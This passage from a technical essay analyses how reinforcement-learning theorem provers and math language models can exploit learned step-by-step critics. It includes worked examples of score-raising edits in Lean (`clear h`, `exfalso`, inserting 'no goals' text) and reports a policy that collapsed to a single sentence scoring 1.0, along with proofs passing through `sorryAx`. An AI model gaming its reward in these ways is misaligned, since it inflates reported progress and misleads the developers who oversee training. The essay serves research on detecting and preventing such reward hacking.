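*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when only reaching the goal is rewarded, setting Φ to zero at every ending gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return. Its method gives up the guarantee to speed up learning.

Hu and colleagues make the same choice deliberately. An attempt in their system earns 1 if it passes, plus λΦ(s_T) with λ = 0.25, and one that runs out of time earns only λΦ(s_T). They illustrate the need for this with 24 groups of eight attempts at a data-cleaning task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so pass-or-fail rewards would have taught the agent nothing, but the final Φ varied within every group.

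They also show that the shaped reward can be higher for the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 20 percentage points for λ = 0.25. In the running example, multiplying the critic's reward by 0.25 lowers the success rate below which `clear h` is the better choice from 19% to about 6.5%. A smaller weight therefore confines the problem to harder theorems but doesn't remove it.

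Even when Φ is zero at every ending, a bad critic can slow learning down. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ. After trying each tactic once, such a learner (with γ = 1) would value `clear h` at 0.70 and `constructor` at 0.40, and it would need repeated failures to correct this. A good critic speeds learning up, and Klassen notes that learning would be easy if Φ equaled the true value of each state. Wiewiora's result doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks, and Bahrpeyma stresses that leaving the set of best policies unchanged doesn't guarantee faster learning.

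### The `exfalso` and `simpl` warnings

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues considered two intermediate rewards for QEDCartographer and rejected both. The first rewarded the prover for making a goal simpler. They warn that the prover might learn to run only `exfalso`, which changes the goal to `False`, about as simple as a goal can be. The second penalised tactics that cause an error, which might teach the prover to keep running tactics that can't fail, such as Rocq's simplification tactic `simpl`. Both warnings are arguments for their design rather than experimental results.

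In the running example, a prover could take the first idea as far as `⊢ False`, a state seven characters long. `exfalso` changes the conclusion to `False`, which refers to no variables or hypotheses, so `clear h hc x y c` can then delete them all. A critic that scored states only by how short they are would rate few unfinished states higher.

Suppose the penalty for each error is 0.1 points and half of a prover's tactics fail, so that a full attempt at a hard theorem loses 1 point on average, as much as a proof earns. Repeating `simpl` incurs no penalty, so a prover that rarely finds proofs would do better by repeating it than by attempting a proof. Potential-based shaping has no such penalty, because a failed tactic leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 1, an error and a `simpl` that changes nothing both earn zero.

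### When every attempt fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, makes small differences in appearance matter much more. For each theorem, it samples a group of attempts and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the tactics of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of attempts with negative advantages less likely.

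Suppose four attempts at the running example all time out and keep their last scores. Three of them run `constructor`, prove the left half and never find the last `linarith`, so each earns 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. The fourth runs only `clear hc` and earns 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.035, so the advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three attempts and +1.73 for the fourth. Training therefore makes `clear hc` more likely and `constructor` less likely, even though the first three attempts were each one tactic away from a proof.

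The advantages would also have been −0.58 and +1.73 if the fourth attempt had found a proof and the reward were 1 for success and 0 for failure. (Some versions of GRPO use the sample standard deviation, which gives −0.5 and +1.5 here.) *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that when one reward in a group is higher than the rest, and the rest are equal, it gets the same advantage as a lone success, however small the difference. Reducing the weight λ therefore does nothing in a group where every attempt fails, because λ cancels.

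A single success in the group mostly fixes this. With totals of 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 1.50, the successful attempt gets +1.73 and the one with `clear hc` gets −0.49. The problem therefore mostly affects theorems that the policy can't yet prove, which are the ones where a critic's reward was supposed to help. Such theorems can make up most of the training. Hu and colleagues calculate that a policy that solves a task 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time fails all eight in 92%.

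Noise in the critic's score has the same effect as a bias. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisiest for the prompts whose rewards vary least. In text-generation experiments, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but mattered little when they were sparse and noise-free.

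*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants that handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the example become −0.02 and +0.06. In a group with one proof under pass-or-fail rewards, they would be −0.25 and +0.75. The push towards `clear hc` is therefore 12.5 times weaker than the push towards a real proof, but it is still in the wrong direction. If the policy proves 2% of such theorems per attempt, there are about twelve groups of four without a proof for every group with one. If each of the twelve contained an edit like this, their combined push would be about as strong as that from the real proof.

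DAPO drops groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. This rule would remove the misleading group if applied to the proof results, but it would also remove any useful guidance from the critic on that theorem. It would keep the group if applied to the total rewards, because 0.02 and 0.10 differ.

In experiments reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received a shaping reward for predicting what would happen next. Based on these experiments, the paper warns against adding difference-form shaping to GRPO's normalised reward when the task's own rewards vary little within a group. The extreme case is a group in which every attempt fails. If such shaping is unavoidable, the paper recommends subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Hu and colleagues cite this work and consider their own system safe only because its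 Φ measures exact progress, which a learned critic can't guarantee.

### What the final proof check prevents

Lean still checks the finished proof, so none of these tricks can make a false theorem count as proved. In the running example, an attempt that uses `clear h`, `exfalso` or the lossy `generalize` never gets the 1 point for completing the proof.

The check doesn't affect the critic's part of the reward, though, and the harm is wasted search and fewer proofs. Suppose a policy proves a hard theorem in 5% of attempts, then learns to begin 30% of its attempts with an edit that makes the goal unprovable. Its success rate per attempt falls to 3.5%, and its chance of finding a proof in eight independent attempts drops from 34% to 25%. Harmless edits such as `clear hc` have a smaller effect, mainly using up tactics and time.

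During such training, the average reward could rise while the number of proved theorems falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the prover was improving.

### When exploitation should not arise

Suppose training gives a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is the critic's score, sets Φ to zero whenever an attempt ends, and credits each tactic with all the rewards that follow it. An edit can then raise the expected total reward only by raising the expected reward for the proof itself. This guarantee holds however bad the critic is, but small departures from the scheme weaken it.

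One such departure is a mismatch in the discount. If training discounts later rewards by γ but the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the scores no longer cancel exactly. Each visit to a state adds a fraction 1 − γ of its discounted score to the total, which is like rewarding the prover with a small part of the score at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a final score of zero, running `clear h` and waiting for the rest of the 20 tactics earns about 0.12 more than it should.

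Crediting tactics only with their immediate reward is worse. `clear h` then gets 0.20, and whichever tactic happens to come last gets the 0.70 deduction for the timeout.

The critic may also change during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to a changing Φ, as long as each state has the same score when the prover leaves it as when it arrived. If the critic scores a state 0.60 when the prover arrives and an update lowers this to 0.50 before it leaves, the prover gains an extra 0.10 in reward without getting closer to a proof.

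If timeouts keep their last score, preventing gaming depends on the critic itself. Hu and colleagues require that Φ be 0 for the untouched task and for 14 deliberate attempts to game it, that it rise along a correct solution, and that it reach 1 exactly when the final check passes. A program with access to the right answer can meet these conditions. To meet them, a proof critic would have to give low scores to the states after `clear h` and `exfalso`, and to any other dead end the policy might discover. A low average excess in a paired-edit test wouldn't be enough, because a policy in training can learn to repeat the one edit with the largest excess.

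Another safeguard, which Ji and colleagues used for their goal-count bonus, is to give the critic's reward only when Lean accepts the whole proof. Successful proofs could still contain padding if training rewarded the scores themselves or only increases in them. If training rewarded the differences between successive scores, with γ = 1, padding would earn nothing. But then all successful proofs of a theorem would earn the same total and all failures would earn zero, so the critic would add no information for the policy beyond the result of the proof check.

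## What has happened when models were trained on such signals?

A direct test of the previous section's calculations would be to train a prover on the score of a learned tactic-state critic and count display edits and lossy edits during training. Published runs of this kind are hard to find. The provers with well-documented critics use them to guide search, and their policies are rewarded for finished proofs. The best-measured case of a model exploiting a learned step-by-step score comes from mathematics written in ordinary language.

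### Provers that train alongside a critic

NanoProof comes fairly close to training on such signals. Kripner and Straka train its policy and critic together in a loop of searching and learning, and the critic reads the printed state. But the reward for an attempt is minus the depth of the finished proof, and the loop adds only completed proofs to the training data. A high score might lead the search to run `clear h`, but the goal can't be proved after that, so the policy never gets an example to imitate. The simplification step also removes useless tactics like `clear hc` before storing a proof.

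The critic still has some influence, since it affects which proofs the search finds. Three independent training runs ended with success rates between 51.2% and 51.6% on miniF2F's validation problems, which gives no sign of a collapse. The paper's figures for circular tactics and simplified proofs cover whole runs, so they can't show whether useless tactics became more common during training.

The known failures of proof critics come from search with fixed models. LeanProgress proved far fewer theorems when it ranked states by its critic's scores alone, and MPS-Prover's search repeated favoured tactics and oversimplified goals. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found that a search's solve rate was 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points lower when it followed a critic's scores without Lean's results. Training is a harsher test because a policy can learn to reach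 states whose scores are undeservedly high.

### How process reward models react to edits

*Reward Under Attack* examines process reward models, which score the steps of a written solution. It covers two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, much as some proof critics do, and the paper uses the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the paper uses the lowest step score instead.

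The paper's mildest test edits existing solutions and compares the scores before and after. GPT-4o either changed the style and left the mathematics alone, or introduced a fault. The table gives the average change for the two larger models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
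| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. This counts against the simple story that a learned scorer is bound to react to length and wording. The weakness of these models was in the faults they missed. Skywork took off only 0.15 on average for an unjustified assumption, and Qwen hardly reacted when the question disappeared, rather like the HolStep classifiers that did equally well without the theorem. (The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably catching swapped questions, with a typical drop of about 0.8, which is hard to square with the average of 0.20 in its own table.)

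A harsher test is to search for text that raises the score of a wrong solution. The paper's method used the reward model's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens to add to eight flawed solutions, then added the same tokens to eight others. This raised the small Skywork model's score on the second eight from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245, so the attack raised scores substantially on only one of the three models. It also requires access to the reward model's internals, which a policy in training doesn't have.

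### What reinforcement learning did with the scores

The last test in *Reward Under Attack* needs no such access. The paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using the reward model's score as the only reward.

With the small Skywork model as the scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen as the scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a model that looks for mistakes gives it the highest score. The paper's abstract summarizes the two runs together as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but only the Qwen run clearly fits both figures.

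The paper tested what the Skywork run had learned by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Their average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%. The paper attributes this share of the gain to style.

The percentage is slightly uncertain because the comparison leaves the untrained policy's solutions in their original wording. If rewording also lowered their scores by 0.02, the average drop for ordinary solutions with the larger Skywork model, the share due to style would be 38%. Accuracy on the training problems barely moved, so almost the whole rise in the score was undeserved, including the 57% not attributed to style. That part presumably comes from content that looks more like a good solution but is still wrong.

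The result for rewording also seems to conflict with the table above, where rewording lowered Skywork's figure by only 0.02. The two figures come from models of different sizes, which may fully explain the difference. But GPT-4o's rewordings sample ordinary variation, while reinforcement learning searches for whatever wording scores best, so it can find a weakness in a scorer that is stable under ordinary rewording. A paired-edit test of a proof critic should therefore include states from a policy already trained on the critic's score.

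These runs are close to a worst case. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% accuracy is about one correct answer, and the policy produced very few correct answers for any reward to reinforce. An extra reward for correct answers would have had a limited effect, because at an average accuracy of 4%, at least 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. In those groups, the learned score would still have been GRPO's only training signal.

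### How far this carries over to Lean

In the AIME runs, the policy wrote the text that the reward model scored. In Lean, the policy writes tactics and Lean generates the state, which rules out several of the failures above. The policy can't swap the theorem for another, change its numbers, or add an assumption without proving it. The closest equivalent to an empty remark is `skip`, which is rewarded only if training gives the score as a reward at every step.

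But the policy can still change the text through legal tactics. It can clear, rename, abbreviate and duplicate hypotheses, and it can even write whatever it likes into the state. Running `let s := "no goals"` at the start of the running example gives:

```
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
s : String := "no goals"
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

This changes only how the state is displayed, and the usual three tactics still finish the proof. A critic that had learned to recognise finished proofs by the words `no goals` might score the state far too high. Hypothesis names could be used in a similar way, since Lean accepts almost any text between « and » as a name. A prover can therefore insert misleading text even though Lean writes the state. Nobody seems to have observed a prover doing this, and a policy that learned from ordinary proofs would hardly ever propose such a tactic. Common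 tactics like `clear` and `have` are a more realistic worry, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy sometimes tries.

The reward models in *Reward Under Attack* mostly ignored style edits and overlooked broken logic. These results suggest that missed logical errors deserve more attention than sensitivity to style, which is what the phrase "surface features" brings to mind. A proof critic would make the same kind of mistake if it gave a good score to the state after `clear h`, which is tidy and familiar but impossible to prove. It is unknown whether proof critics do this.

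### Rewarding the tactics that Lean accepts

Lean can supply feedback on each step without a learned estimate. Ji and colleagues based this feedback on a surface feature, giving a bonus for reducing the number of goals, and the bonus did slightly worse than plain rewards for success and failure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* instead rewards tactics according to whether Lean accepts them.

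The prover writes a whole proof and Lean checks it. If the proof succeeds, every tactic in it gets a score of 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. Training subtracts the success rate of the group of attempts from each score and applies the result to the tactic's first token, which is usually its name. It then adds the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole proof.

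The paper tests this on two provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, using miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Training | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
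| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Using both rewards was at least as good as using the whole-proof reward alone in every column, but the gains were small. The largest on miniF2F was 1.3 points, or about three problems. Most of that gain may not come from rewarding accepted tactics. When accepted and failing tactics in a failed proof received the same penalty of −0.1, STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of miniF2F, though its ProofNet score fell to 18.1%.

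The scheme has no way to recognise an accepted tactic that contributes nothing. In a successful proof, `clear hc` gets the same 1 as the tactic that closes the goal. But this creates little incentive to add such tactics. Suppose the prover proves a theorem with probability p, whether or not it runs a useless tactic first. That tactic gets 1 with probability p and −0.05 otherwise, and training subtracts p on average, which leaves

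p − 0.05(1 − p) − p = −0.05(1 − p).

For a theorem that the prover solves half the time, this is −0.025. Training therefore slightly discourages useless tactics on average, and the effect fades as the prover gets more reliable. Average proof length stayed stable in the paper's training runs, which is consistent with this, though length alone wouldn't show whether useless steps had replaced useful ones.

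Lossy edits reveal a more serious problem. Suppose an attempt at the running example consists of `clear h`, `constructor` and `linarith [sq_nonneg y]`. Lean accepts the first two tactics and rejects the third, so they get −0.05, −0.05 and −0.1. `clear h` ruins the proof but gets the same mild penalty as the correct `constructor`, while the largest penalty goes to `linarith`, which would have worked if `h` were still there.

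An example in the paper has the same problem. Faced with a question from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about functions on the integers, the trained prover wrote out nine special cases of the given equation and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't handle a goal of this kind. The paper acknowledges that its scheme punishes only the failing `omega` and doesn't register that the earlier steps led nowhere. (By the paper's own formula those steps do get −0.05, but so would good ones.)

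The paper also relates its rewards to potential-based shaping. In its model of a proof, the chance of success rises with every accepted tactic and drops to zero at the first error. `clear h` doesn't fit that model, because Lean accepts it but the chance still drops to zero. The derivation works backwards from the end of each attempt, so the same state can have different potentials in different attempts. Ng and colleagues' guarantee requires a single potential for each state, and the paper doesn't claim that the guarantee applies.

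The paper does not include a comparison with a learned critic, explaining that Lean lacked the large sets of labelled steps needed to train one. Kripner and Straka have since released 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib, with the distance to the end of the proof marked at each step. This should make the comparison easier, although the trees contain only successful proofs.

Lean's feedback can also have loopholes. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was trained on Lean's verdicts, sometimes writes proofs that exploit a fault in how Lean reports unfinished work. Vamshi and Yang checked for this by having Lean list the axioms behind each accepted proof. With 32 attempts, 4 of the model's 13 apparent solutions on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, depended on the placeholder `sorryAx`. With their tree search, which favours branches where proofs compile, 11 of 27 did. They don't attribute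 this to the search, and their experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the exploit from training. It does show that a final check has to look at the axioms as well as the compiler's verdict to reliably stop false proofs.

### Useless steps without a critic's reward

*ProofOptimizer* showed that provers pad their proofs even without a critic's reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* includes an attempt by STP-Lean, from before the paper's new training, that ends with `exact ⟨h₈, h₉⟩` followed by `<;> assumption` nine times. If `exact` succeeds, it closes the goal, so the nine additions do nothing.

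*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found the same behavior on a much larger scale. Verification conditions are logical statements that must be proved to show that a program is correct, and they tend to be long and deeply nested. The paper's benchmark contains 600 of them, half from real C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. More than 64% of the Lean proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B wrote for them degenerated into repeated, meaningless tactics. The paper's example is a run of lines like `have h16 := h0` and `have h17 := h1`, which copy existing hypotheses under new names.

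Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on whether Lean accepted its proofs, not on a tactic-state critic's scores, so critic reward can't have caused the repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the statements overwhelms provers. The results fit that explanation, since Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 2.17% of the benchmark with eight attempts per problem, compared with 88.1% of miniF2F with 32. But Xu and colleagues don't report how often such repetition occurs on easier problems, so the comparison is incomplete.

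Any study of a critic's effect on training therefore needs a second prover that trains on the same theorems without the critic's score. Some of the theorems should be too hard for this prover, because the repetition and the influence of a critic's reward are both likely to be strongest on those. Reinforcement learning could also increase the copying of hypotheses, since the policy already produces dozens of copies. If a critic has learned that facts accumulate towards the end of a proof, each copy might raise the critic's score.

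### Training the scorer against an adversary

One response to exploitation is to look for a scorer's weaknesses while training it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this with two language models, a generator and a reward model. The generator is given a correct step from a written solution and is trained to make it wrong in a way that the reward model still accepts. It receives a reward of 1 if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for each correct judgement and −1 for each mistake. Half of its training examples are original steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still catch earlier kinds of errors.

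The generator's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about dice, it at first miscounted the odd faces, and later took an unweighted average of probabilities that needed a weighted one.

The paper reports that when its reward model guided other language models in solving problems, the average gain over the strongest earlier method for training reward models was 3.4 points, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. The gains in its main results table are smaller, averaging 2.3 points across all four solvers and five benchmarks, and 3.1 points on JEEBench.

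Juneja and colleagues also used the scores as a reward for training a 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-12B:

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Reward model trained by the earlier method | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

Training on either learned reward gave higher final accuracy than training on the reward for correct answers, so training on a step-by-step score doesn't always end as it did in *Reward Under Attack*. Adversarial training can't be the only reason, because training on the earlier reward model didn't collapse either. The policy's starting point probably matters a good deal. Gemma could already solve most of the MATH500 problems, while the small model in the AIME runs solved almost none of its own. The table gives only final accuracy, so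 it doesn't show whether the scores rose faster than the policy's ability.

This method would need a different target to train a proof critic. Its generator loses a point for any step that is still correct, so it never produces steps that are true but useless, such as adding 0 ≤ c² to the running example. In Lean, the generator could instead propose legal tactics and be rewarded with the excess from the paired-edit test. The critic would then train on the resulting states, with the measured solve rates as labels. Lean could supply some of these labels without running the policy, because a checked counterexample sets the label to zero. Juneja and colleagues had to judge whether a corrupted step was wrong by comparing it with a reference solution, using text similarity and matching numbers. Provable states would still need repeated runs of the policy, and their labels would go out of date as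 the policy improved.
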